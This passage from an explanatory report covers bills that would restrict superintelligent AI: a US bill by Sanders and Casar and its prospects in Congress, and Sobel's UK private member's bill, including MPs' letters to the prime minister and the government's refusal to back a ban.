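The Los Angeles Times reported that Sanders and Casar's bill faces long odds in Congress, which Republicans controlled when the two introduced it. Some current employees of AI companies support the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". All three American bills will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes them first. Their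 sponsors would then have to introduce them again, which would give Sanders and Casar a chance to settle on one definition.

Sobel's is a private member's bill, introduced by an individual MP without government support. Such bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time, according to Pinsent Masons. The Commons scheduled its second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, for 13 November 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach. Ministers were considering narrower measures on national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo,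 2026). Sobel argued that the bill would force the government to confront the threat, and he wants AI safety on the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027.
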